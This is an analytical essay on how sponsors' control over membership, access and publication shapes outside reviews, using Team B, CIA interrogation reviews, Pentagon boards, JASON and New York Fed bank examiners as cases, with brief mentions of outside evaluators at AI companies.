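Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) gives members of the advisory board an active role. In *Team B* (1986), Pipes recalled that the CIA made the choices. Bush picked him on the advice of agency staff, after the agency approached two other people. He took two names from a list the agency gave him and proposed nine more. The CIA approved seven of the nine, rejecting one for lack of clearances and another without explanation. The board may have had more say over the two technical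 panels, but on either account the people who wanted or ran the review also controlled its membership.

Team B's members wrote in the introduction to their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), that they had been "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, a general who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

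Their instructions also favored a hawkish conclusion. They were to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates implied and, if so, what had gone wrong with the estimates. Pipes asked CIA officials whether his panel should act as judges or advocates. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimates.

The panel received the data Team A used and whatever else it requested, although members had to read the most sensitive papers at CIA headquarters. Its main constraint was time, since it had only twelve weeks. When the CIA asked it to avoid "recriminations" over past estimates, the panel refused.

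### What the panel concluded

Team B accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Satellites and listening devices showed analysts what weapons the Soviet Union had but not what they were for. Team B argued that the analysts inferred the weapons' purpose from American thinking. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed the Soviet arsenal was a deterrent. Team B concluded from Soviet military writings and the scale of the Soviet buildup that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

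The two teams met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The agency sent young analysts to argue with Team B's generals, senior officials and professors, and Pipes recalled that one question from the panel left an analyst speechless. Team A's October draft had differed little from earlier estimates. Pipes wrote that by 2 December the draft agreed with Team B on all essential points, and he suspected that Bush had stepped in.

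The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The agencies had also begun to change their view before the panel met, and their 1975 estimate had raised the question of whether the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority. Team B probably sped up a change that was already under way.

### What came out later

Missile accuracy gives the clearest test because Soviet engineers measured it. Analysts express it as the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974 American agencies put that radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles that could aim several warheads at separate targets. After the accuracy panel challenged the figure, later estimates were generally about 400 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared these estimates with papers from a Soviet archive,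 which give 650 to 700 metres. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the panel's challenge made the error larger.

The panel's correction was small, and Podvig does not think it mattered much by itself. The agencies made a larger error when they credited improved missiles, first tested in 1977, with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely achieved in 1991 the capability against American missile silos that American agencies had reported a decade earlier. The Senate committee had praised the two technical panels as the most rewarding part of the exercise, but it had deliberately avoided judging whose estimates were correct.

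The agencies disagreed about the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The CIA thought it was meant for targets in Europe and China. Team B suggested that it could also attack the United States, and forecast perhaps 500 of them by early 1984. The panel admitted that the Soviet air force had few tankers and had practised little refuelling, but pointed out that American planners treated their own FB-111, another bomber of limited range, as an intercontinental weapon because tankers could refuel it. Team B was inferring what Soviet planners might do from what American planners did, the same error it had found in the CIA's work. Raymond Garthoff, who had once helped to write the estimates, reviewed their record in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. He found that the Backfire did end up in regional roles, and he dismissed a theory Team B had taken seriously, that the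 SA-5 anti-aircraft missile could shoot down ballistic missiles.

Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. The Soviet navy had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound. The panel had no evidence of a working system, found the absence of one "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. It treated the failure to find a system as a hint that one existed, so no search could have disproved its suggestion.

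Team B was right that the estimates of the 1960s were too low. In 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371. Garthoff confirms the underestimate and shows that the 1965 forecast rested on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted only a satisfactory deterrent. He also finds mirror-imaging, which Team B had criticized in 1976, in the way the agencies underrated Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia.

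Soviet intentions are harder to check. After the Cold War, senior Soviet officers said they had not sought the ability to strike first or to win a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this testimony needs corroboration because the officers had reason to present their conduct favorably. He finds some in a decision made around 1970 to put the new missiles in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Team B relied on Soviet military journals that did discuss winning a nuclear war, but it was wrong to treat what officers wrote for each other as a reliable guide to what the leadership was building.

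### The Senate's criticism and the defence

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the idea of outside review legitimate and thought some of Team B's criticisms were valid. But it found the panel on Soviet objectives so one-sided that "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It also blamed the CIA for sending junior staff to debate famous men and for monitoring the panel loosely, and it regretted the leaks that put garbled accounts in the newspapers. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

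Two members of the committee defended the panel. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a review meant to find out why the estimates had been wrong should use people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, would have used analysts who doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. Wallop's point is a good one, and the Soviet archives have since made it possible to check the estimates. That evidence does not favour Team B on missile accuracy, but Wallop could not have known that in 1978.

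Pipes made much the same complaint about the Senate committee's reviewers that the committee made about him. He objected that its staff had given the drafting to Harold Ford, a recently retired CIA employee, so people from the agency Team B had reviewed were judging Team B. He also said no member of Team B had testified, although Ford had briefly interviewed some of them. An earlier draft of the committee's report had accused the panel of conspiring with the advisory board and of reaching its conclusions before seeing the evidence. The committee dropped the personal accusations from the published version after Pipes, Nitze and Graham objected.

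Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Team B could have had that influence even if most of its specific claims were wrong.

Moynihan's argument is sound if everyone treats the panel as an advocate, but a reader who takes its report as a verdict will overestimate how informative it is. Suppose the reader thinks the estimates are equally likely to be too mild or about right. A panel with no prior opinion might call them too mild 80% of the time when they were, and 20% of the time when they were not. Its criticism would raise the reader's probability that they were too mild from 50% to 80%. A panel of known pessimists might make the same criticism 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, which would raise the probability only to 54%. The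 pessimists' approval would be much more informative, lowering the probability to 20%.

This problem differs from deference. A deferential reviewer's private letters, early drafts or later memoirs may contradict the report. Pipes, however, had criticised détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, for years before 1976, and he was still defending Team B's conclusions in 1986. His panel depended little on continued access because it was due to dissolve within months. Attacking the CIA did not end his career in government either, and he joined the National Security Council staff under President Reagan in 1981.

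### The law on balance

Congress had already tried to deal with one-sided panels through the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act requires most committees that advise the executive branch to have a charter, announce their meetings, open them to the public unless an exemption applies, and make their records available. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the officials who appoint its members must not unduly influence its advice.

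The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts any committee that the CIA sets up or uses, so it did not require Bush to balance the views on Team B. Congress later gave the Director of National Intelligence a narrower exemption, which covers only committees that cannot comply for reasons of national security.

In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel welcomed the Federal Advisory Committee Act but saw ways around it. Agencies could close meetings by citing exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for classified material, and faced no penalty for citing one wrongly. The advisory committee act also seemed not to cover the committees of the National Research Council, which made up nearly half of the government's scientific advisory system. Courts have since disagreed about whether they can enforce the act's balance requirement.

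### The Pentagon's boards

The Pentagon's boards do come under the act. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, advised on technology and weapons, and the Defense Policy Board, created in 1985, advises on strategy. The secretary of defense appoints the members, who are mostly former officials, retired officers, executives and academics. They serve part-time, hold clearances and receive classified briefings. The Policy Board holds almost all its meetings in private, and senior officials set the questions for the Science Board's studies. The secretary therefore has most of the powers over these boards that sponsors usually have over outside reviewers.

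Even so, a board that the secretary appoints can give unwelcome advice. Primack and von Hippel report that in 1970 a Defense Science Board task force told the secretary that the department could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. The Nixon administration revised the secrecy rules far more modestly.

In March 2003, as American troops invaded Iraq, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that at least nine of the Policy Board's 30 members had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defence contracts in 2001 and 2002, and that four members were registered lobbyists. Members disclosed their interests to the Pentagon, but it did not make the disclosures public.

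Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, resigned as the board's chairman the same week. Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company, had hired him to help win government approval for its sale to Asian investors, and most of his $725,000 fee depended on that approval. He remained an ordinary member until early 2004. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had not broken the ethics rules.

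The count shows that members had an interest in defence spending, but not that it changed their advice. Outsiders could not compare the advice with the interests, because the meetings were closed. A financial interest can also make access more valuable to a member. A consultant whose clients value his seat on the board has more to lose by offending the secretary, so his *V* in the *q* × *V* condition is higher.

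In an April 2004 review of advisory committees across the government, GAO found that some agencies appointed experts as "representatives" of outside groups even though the agencies wanted the experts' own judgement. Representatives do not have to meet the federal conflict-of-interest rules that apply to members appointed as temporary government employees, so agencies could appoint these experts without checking them for conflicts. GAO also found that many agencies did not collect enough information about members' views to know whether a committee was balanced, and it recommended clearer guidance on both points.

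Stricter screening can exclude the most expert candidates. The lawyer Frederick Anderson, who had served on National Academies panels for 30 years, argued in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that the more expertise a candidate has, the more likely the candidate is to have a conflict or bias. He preferred that panelists disclose their conflicts and biases to one another and let argument among colleagues correct them. Anderson admitted that his evidence was impressionistic, and he was writing about civilian science panels. His remedy also requires members who disagree enough to correct each other, which Team B did not have.

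### Replacing the members

Since 2020, three defence secretaries have removed many board members at once. In November 2020, after President Trump had lost the election, the Pentagon under acting secretary Christopher Miller dismissed eleven members of the Policy Board, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. In December it replaced members of the Defense Business Board, which advises on management, with appointees including Corey Lewandowski, Trump's former campaign manager. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, wrote later that month that such appointments could skew a board's studies.

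In early 2021 Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered hundreds of members off the Pentagon's advisory boards, including those Miller had appointed late in his tenure, and suspended most of the boards' work during a review. In April 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth also removed nearly all members. Early in 2026 the department merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, which advised on commercial technology, to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

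Removals on this scale matter mainly because they let a secretary refill a board with people who share the administration's views. They do not necessarily make members more deferential, since a member who expects to leave with the next administration anyway has less to gain by staying quiet.

### JASON

JASON, the group of academic scientists whose 1966 report on the bombing of North Vietnam failed to persuade President Johnson, insists on choosing its own members. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this prevents officials from skewing its studies by appointing allies. A weakness of self-selection is that members may choose people who think as they do.

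The Pentagon controls much of the money. In 2019 Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, abruptly refused to renew his office's sponsorship of the group. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, took over temporarily. The federation does not link Griffin's decision to any particular report, so the decision is weak evidence of retaliation. It does show that a group can choose all its own members and still depend on a sponsor for access.

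Congress then directed the Defense Department to keep using JASON, but the department requested no money for it in the following budget. The House added $3 million to cover the group's overheads.

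## Two reviews of the CIA's interrogation program

Team B's critics blamed its conclusions on the choice of members, since the CIA had given the panel the files it asked for. Two later reviews of another CIA program, the harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, had different rights to evidence. In 2005 the agency hired two outsiders to judge whether the interrogations worked. In 2009 the Senate committee that had criticised the Team B exercise began its own investigation of them, and it could threaten to subpoena evidence.

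Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a continuing serious threat. The agency held them in secret prisons abroad. From 2002 it used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, slamming prisoners against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the CIA held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39.

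The CIA told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that the techniques had saved lives by producing intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise. The Justice Department relied on that claim when it judged the techniques legal in May 2005 and again in July 2007. A study that found them useless would therefore have weakened the program's legal basis as well as its reputation.

### The Inspector General's request

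John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, finished a critical review of the program in May 2004. He recommended that the agency work with independent outside experts to study how effective each technique was, and then decide whether it still needed that technique.

The CIA first assigned the review to two of its own senior officers from outside the Counterterrorism Center, which ran the program. They relied on briefings from the Center's staff, a discussion with three of its managers and nine documents, including an article by the contract psychologists who had devised the techniques. They called the program a success but did not assess the techniques, because they thought doing so would break federal rules on human experiments. They also told the CIA to leave prisons and interrogations to experienced law enforcement officers, which was unwelcome advice to the Center.

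In January 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, asked Helgerson whether this met his recommendation, and Helgerson said it did not. Because each generation of officers had been left to improvise, he wanted the agency to learn from its records of what it had already done. He was not asking for "guinea pig research".

That March, the head of the Counterterrorism Center proposed an independent "blue ribbon" commission. According to a CIA paper from the same month, nationally respected political figures known for independence and fairness should lead the study. The agency engaged two people, whose names it has kept secret.

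### Two outsiders and the program's own files

Both outsiders reported to Goss in September 2005. The CIA's *Response to Request from Director for Assessment of EIT Effectiveness* (2005), which the agency released in 2016, contains their memos with much of the text blacked out. According to the Senate committee, the CIA had asked them to review the whole program, which was broader than the technique-by-technique study Helgerson wanted. The memos describe a narrower task, to judge how well the techniques produced intelligence. Nobody asked them to consider whether the techniques were legal.

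One reviewer wrote that he had been "heavily reliant on the willingness" of the Center's staff to supply the facts behind his conclusions. He also interviewed CIA analysts, medical staff, contractors, people from the inspector general's office and FBI agents. He admitted that neither his background nor his field particularly suited him to judging interrogation techniques. But he reported that CIA officers considered the program a great success, and he agreed with them. He added that it had no doubt saved countless American lives. The committee noted that his verdict covered everything detainees had told the CIA, whether or not interrogators had used the techniques on them. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA reportedly declined to closely evaluate harsh interrogations* describes one report as a glowing review of about ten pages, written by a former government official who was not an interrogation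 expert.

The other reviewer was more sceptical. He wrote that the two had received everything they requested, but that classification had restricted them to material the program office provided. He concluded that there was "no objective way" to tell whether the techniques worked. Secrecy prevented him from comparing the program with others, such as police interrogations, and nobody could know whether gentler methods would have produced the same intelligence. He noted that the program's spokesmen firmly believed gentler methods would not have.

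The admiring memo is a fairly clear case of deference, because its writer explained why he was in no position to judge and then endorsed the staff's judgement. If the staff would have called the program a success either way, his agreement is almost no evidence that it was one. The sceptical reviewer did not defer, but his conclusion gave Goss no reason to stop the program. Both men had only a small chance of finding a flaw (the low *d* described earlier), and neither appears to have hidden one he had found.

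The reviewers could have tested the CIA's claims without expertise in interrogation, largely by comparing dates. The committee found no record that either had checked whether the intelligence the CIA credited to the techniques came from its detainees during or after the use of the techniques, or whether the agency already had it from another source. In June 2003, for example, Helgerson's staff asked a senior officer of the Counterterrorism Center for a case in which a CIA detainee's information had led to a terrorist's arrest. The officer cited Majid Khan, whose information had led the FBI to Iyman Faris, but Khan had not been in CIA custody when he gave it.

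The committee later checked the 20 examples of success the CIA had cited most often and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the government already had the information from elsewhere, or the detainee had given it before interrogators used the techniques.

### Six million pages in a leased building

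The Senate's investigation began after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its early interrogations. General Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables described the sessions well enough, and offered to let it read them. Two committee staff members spent months of nights and weekends at the CIA reading the cables, and found that the interrogations had been far harsher than the agency had told the committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 for a full study.

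The committee wanted the documents in its own offices, while the CIA wanted the staff to read them in a building it leased in northern Virginia. The two sides also disagreed over whether to redact the names of officers, foreign partners and prison sites. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) recounts that the committee said it would subpoena unredacted documents. To avoid a long court fight, the agency agreed to supply them, on condition that the staff worked in its building on its computers.

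In letters, the committee's leaders and Leon Panetta, the CIA director from 2009, arranged for the committee's staff to have a separate computer drive. The committee asked that technicians be the only CIA employees with access to it, and that they share nothing from it with colleagues without the committee's agreement. Panetta replied that other CIA staff would also need access for tasks such as loading and organising documents. Nobody signed a final agreement. Each time the committee's staff logged in, they accepted a standard warning that the CIA might monitor them and that they had no expectation of privacy.

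Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the committee, said on the Senate floor in March 2014 that the CIA had hired contractors to read each of the 6.2 million pages several times before handing them over, without an index (*Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report*, 2014). The process took more than three years, and the CIA put its cost at more than $40 million. The White House withheld about 9,400 further documents while it considered claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications from Congress. The committee asked for them in writing three times in 2013 and received no response.

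### Missing documents and a search

In 2010 committee staff noticed that documents they had been given were disappearing. By Feinstein's account, the CIA removed about 870 documents or pages in February and another 50 or so in May. CIA personnel first denied it, then blamed the technicians, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA accountability board counted 926 documents and said the agency had released them by mistake before screening them for privilege. After a White House review, the CIA returned most of them and kept the rest. The CIA's head of congressional affairs apologised, and the White House agreed there would be no more removals.

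The staff had also found drafts of what was later called the Panetta Review, a set of summaries that CIA employees had written of the documents going to the committee. Feinstein said the employees acknowledged significant wrongdoing in the drafts, including points the CIA disputed in its official reply to the study in June 2013. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the staff's system. After the reply arrived, staff removed sensitive names from a printed portion of the drafts and took it to a safe in the Senate, without first submitting it for the CIA review that the 2009 letters required.

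In January 2014, soon after the CIA refused to give the committee the complete Panetta Review, two of the agency's lawyers had three technicians search the committee's drive for copies, and they found some. On 14 January the director, John Brennan, ordered the inquiry to stop, and the next day he told Feinstein about the search. The CIA's Office of Security continued anyway and reconstructed some of the committee staff's emails. In February the agency's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogations, and Feinstein said his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the committee's study. She called the referral a potential attempt to intimidate her staff.

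In July the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) largely supported her. David Buckley, Helgerson's successor, concluded that all five employees had improperly entered the committee's files, that the technicians had not been forthcoming with his investigators, and that the accusation against the Senate staff had no factual basis. The CIA's search tool had been faulty for years. According to an account of Buckley's findings quoted by emptywheel (2015), a national security blog, a Senate staff member had warned the agency in November 2012 that the tool was indexing the committee's own work. Dilanian reported for the Associated Press that Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

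Brennan then convened an accountability board, which disagreed with Buckley and recommended no discipline. Buckley thought the 2009 letters had created a common understanding that the committee's drive was off limits except for technical maintenance. The board found no clear agreement and pointed out that CIA staff had often searched the drive for the agency's own documents, sometimes because Senate staff asked them to. It blamed the email search on poor communication and said the search involved five messages of no consequence.

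The board's argument about searching for misplaced files had some merit, but the committee's letter had asked that technicians not pass information from the drive to other CIA staff, and in January 2014 they passed it to the lawyers. The board also agreed that reading the emails was improper. Brennan had told it to examine only the conduct of CIA officers, so the CIA had again set the scope of a review of itself.

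Although the committee's staff were legally independent of the CIA, they were quite dependent on it in practice. The agency owned the computers they used and monitored what they did on them. After this monitoring flagged one staff member's conduct in late 2009, that person left the team.

### Eight months of redaction

In April 2014 the committee voted 11–3 to send its findings and executive summary to the president for declassification. The CIA returned the text on 1 August with proposed redactions, and the committee and the agency argued over them until December. The full study of more than 6,700 pages stayed secret. Feinstein chose not to seek its release because that would have delayed the summary.

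The committee agreed to replace some exact dates with vaguer ones and the names of some senior officials with pseudonyms. The executive branch then blacked out every pseudonym for CIA personnel and the letters that stood for countries with secret prisons, as in "Country J". The CIA had a duty to protect undercover officers and foreign partners. But without pseudonyms, readers cannot follow one officer through the narrative, which makes it hard to tell whether a few people or many gave the inaccurate accounts. The committee kept the dates and sources that support its main argument, so outsiders can still check much of that argument.

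The CIA's right to redact did not let it block publication forever, because the Senate's 1976 resolution creating the committee allows the full Senate to vote to publish information over a president's objection. Private reviewers who accept redaction terms have no such fallback. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepted such terms for their work inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

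### The case against the study

The CIA (2014) sent the committee its reply in June 2013 and published it with the summary. It conceded that it had never performed a comprehensive, independent analysis of the techniques' effectiveness, and that it had allowed a conflict of interest among the contractors who designed and used them. It disputed other findings. For example, it did not consider the difference between its old figure of fewer than 100 detainees and the committee's 119 substantively meaningful. It also argued that any systematic study of the techniques would have faced serious obstacles, including the lack of a control group. Three former directors and three former deputy directors went further in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which the Congressional Research Service's *Perspectives on the Senate Select Committee* (2015) lists as "Ex-CIA Directors: Interrogations Saved Lives".

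Six Republicans on the committee wrote a long dissent, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They complained mainly that the staff had interviewed no CIA officials. The Republicans had withdrawn from the study in 2009, after Attorney General Eric Holder widened a criminal investigation of the interrogations, because they expected witnesses to refuse to talk. The CIA did decline to compel its employees to appear. But Holder closed the investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study, and the staff still did not call the witnesses.

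Feinstein argued in defence that the staff had used interviews by the inspector general and the CIA's oral history program. But those interviewers had asked their own questions, and officials never had the chance to explain the documents that looked worst for them. This gap matters a good deal for findings about what officials knew or intended, but much less for findings about whether a piece of intelligence arrived before or after an interrogation.

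The dissenters also called the study partisan. They cited Brennan's remark, before he became director, that it read like a "prosecutor's brief". They objected that the committee had not let the intelligence agencies check the draft before its 9–6 vote in December 2012, and that the study made no recommendations although its terms of reference called for them. They also pointed out that the summary mentioned Hayden, who became director in 2006, more than 200 times, but George Tenet, who had approved the techniques, only 62 times. These counts are weak evidence of bias, because Hayden briefed the full committee and so made many of the statements the study examined.

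Their specific corrections carry more weight. The original text said that interrogators had used the techniques on at least seven detainees almost immediately, so nobody could know whether gentler methods would have worked. The dissenters replied that this was no evidence that such methods would have worked, and the committee softened the passage. The sceptical reviewer of 2005 had similarly said that nobody could know how the alternatives would have turned out. The evidence is therefore strong against the CIA's claims of success, but weaker for the committee's broader finding that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information.

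### Access, authority and politics

The committee could expose the false claims of success because its staff had the cables and could look up when each piece of information had arrived. The two outsiders could not, because they relied on what the program office supplied. The sceptical reviewer said he received everything he had requested, but the record does not show whether he or his colleague ever asked for the cables. Helgerson had much better access than either of them, yet the committee found that his 2004 review repeated inaccurate statements by CIA staff about what the interrogations had achieved. A reviewer with access still has to spend time comparing the staff's claims with the files. The committee's staff did that for years, while the outsiders delivered their memos within about six months of the first proposal for a panel.

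The committee's legal authority got it access and protected it once relations with the CIA turned hostile. The CIA gave up the unredacted files when it faced a subpoena, and it could not dismiss the reviewers after the fight over the Panetta Review. The two outsiders in 2005 could not have made the CIA continue with their review if it had lost patience with them.

The committee had the same authority in 2005, though, and achieved little, because politics largely decided when it could use its power. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, then its vice chairman and a Democrat in a Republican Senate, sought an investigation that year without success. In 2006 the CIA refused to give the full committee documents he had requested, and until that September it briefed only the chairman and vice chairman. By March 2009 the Democrats controlled the Senate, the destruction of the tapes was public, and President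 Obama had ended the program. The agency was then handing over the records of a closed program under a director who had not run it, whereas in 2005 a harsh verdict could have stopped interrogations still under way.

Politics probably also affected how each side interpreted the evidence. Senators of the two parties disagreed about whether Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee subjected to the techniques, had helped locate Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda member captured in Karachi in September 2002. The majority wrote that CIA records contained no indication that Abu Zubaydah had provided information on bin al-Shibh's whereabouts. The dissenters cited records in which Abu Zubaydah identified bin al-Shibh in photographs and said enough for interrogators to conclude that bin al-Shibh was in Karachi with a senior al-Qaeda planner. Both sides had access to the same documents, so access cannot explain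 the disagreement.

Partisanship is a poor explanation for the rest of the study. The dissenters devoted chapters to rebutting eight of its 20 conclusions, but these did not include the findings that the interrogations were brutal, that the CIA had managed the program badly, or that it had failed to evaluate the techniques properly. The dissenters may still have disagreed with those findings, but the CIA itself had conceded the last one. If Feinstein described the Panetta Review accurately, CIA employees who read the same files in 2009 and 2010 also reached many of the committee's conclusions, and they had no reason to favour Senate Democrats. The public cannot check her description because the CIA has refused to release the review.

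## Bank examiners stationed inside banks

The Senate committee obtained the CIA's cables because it could threaten a subpoena, but it could make that threat only when politics allowed. American bank supervisors always have a comparable power. Banks must by law give them the information they ask for, and some supervisors work inside the largest banks all year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has cited these supervisors as a precedent for putting outside reviewers inside AI companies.

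### What a resident examiner can do

Three federal agencies supervise American commercial banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks. State banking departments also examine state-chartered banks.

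Supervisors examine small banks every 12 or 18 months but keep a team on site at the largest ones. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional branch that oversees much of Wall Street, had a floor at Goldman Sachs. Its team included business-line specialists, who studied how the bank made its money, and risk specialists, who each covered one field, such as credit or legal compliance. The team met executives, requested internal documents and heard about some deals before they closed.

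A bank has few of the powers that sponsors have over invited reviewers. It does not pick the examiners, set their questions or decide whether they return. If the examiners find a serious problem, their agency can remove the bank's senior managers, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop the practice. The agency does not lose access after a harsh finding, so *q* in the condition *B* > *q* × *V* is close to zero. Neither side may publish the findings, because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank, so the public cannot check the examiners' work.

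A bank can escape a strict agency by changing its charter, which also changes its supervisor. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did this in 2007, after the OCC began looking harder at its property appraisals and the Fed objected to one of its main types of mortgage. It moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it oversaw. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis.

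Cooperation also matters because examiners can compel a bank to answer any question, but they have to know what to ask. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman emailed the New York Fed's team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that closed that Sunday. Santander would pay Goldman to hold some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement early. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained recordings in which one examiner, after a meeting with Goldman about the deal, worried that pressing the bank might make it less willing to volunteer information about such deals later.

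### David Beim's study of the New York Fed

In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker. In 1997 he had advised the New York Fed to monitor banks continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year.

Dudley gave Beim eight senior staff members and let him ask anyone any question, on condition that the results stay secret. The team interviewed dozens of employees. Beim later said the secrecy emboldened his team because nobody had to hold back for fear of exposure.

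The 27-page report described an institution that worked by consensus. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and each layer of review softened their findings, so the bank under examination received milder language and weaker demands. The staff had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them, but Beim found that those meetings never ended with a decision to act.

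Several employees said supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. Risk specialists complained that the relationship managers, then the examiners stationed at each bank, controlled access to it. One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim attributed some of the deference to the ordinary wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day.

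Senior officers asked Beim to take out the remark about capture, but he refused. He gave Dudley the report as a draft, expecting him to ask for changes. Dudley thanked him, and Beim never heard from him about it again. In 2011 the commission that Congress had set up to investigate the crisis published the report among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed.

The interviews are good evidence of what the staff believed but weaker evidence that deference caused the New York Fed to miss the crisis. Employees of an institution that has just failed have a reason to blame their managers, and Beim had no supervisor that was less deferential to compare it with. Like the cleared science advisers, he saw everything and reported it candidly, but his sponsor could shelve the report.

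### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would speak up, even if some were disruptive. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her at Goldman. Her task was to determine whether Goldman had a comprehensive, firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011.

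Segarra concluded that Goldman did not have a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Goldman took months and two requests to hand over its divisions' policies, and according to the documents, two divisions had their first policies in December 2011. One executive had told the examiners that there was no single policy. In April 2012 Segarra asked the executive responsible for conflicts whether the bank had a definition of a conflict of interest, and the executive said no. That month the New York Fed's compliance specialists stationed at other banks met to compare findings. According to Segarra and another examiner who was there, the specialists agreed with her.

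In May a business-line specialist pointed out that Goldman's code of conduct, which was on its website, had a section on conflicts of interest. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, then wrote to Segarra that this contradicted her repeated assertions that the bank had no written policy. Segarra thought the code fell far short of the Fed's guidance, which called for a bank-wide framework. ProPublica sent the code to two former or current examiners with experience in the field, and both agreed with her.

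Silva and his deputy spent 40 minutes trying to change Segarra's mind. Silva suggested writing that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, offered to go through her evidence with anyone senior, and said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted her finding. A week later Silva fired her. She had been in the job for seven months. He told her the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

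Segarra had taped about 46 hours of meetings, including the one in which she was fired. She sued the New York Fed, claiming retaliation. In 2014 a judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under. The New York Fed said it had fired her entirely for her performance and rejected the allegations about its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there.

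The disagreement about the finding was fairly narrow, since Silva's wording would also have criticised Goldman, and a section in a code of conduct is arguably a policy, if a poor one. ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reports that Dudley defended the decision at a Senate hearing in November 2014, saying that senior supervisors had thought a policy existed. He did not explain what evidence the committee that overruled Segarra had considered.

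Her superiors' handling of the disagreement is more revealing. They pressed her to withdraw the finding herself, when they could have let her submit it and then overruled it, leaving a record of both views. In an earlier taped meeting, her compliance manager, Johnathon Kim, had advised her to sound less conclusive and to say "definitely" only when there was a consensus. Beim had described the same habits in 2009. But colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, and in the recordings she sometimes cuts people off, so the New York Fed may have fired her for her manner, even if it was wrong about Goldman.

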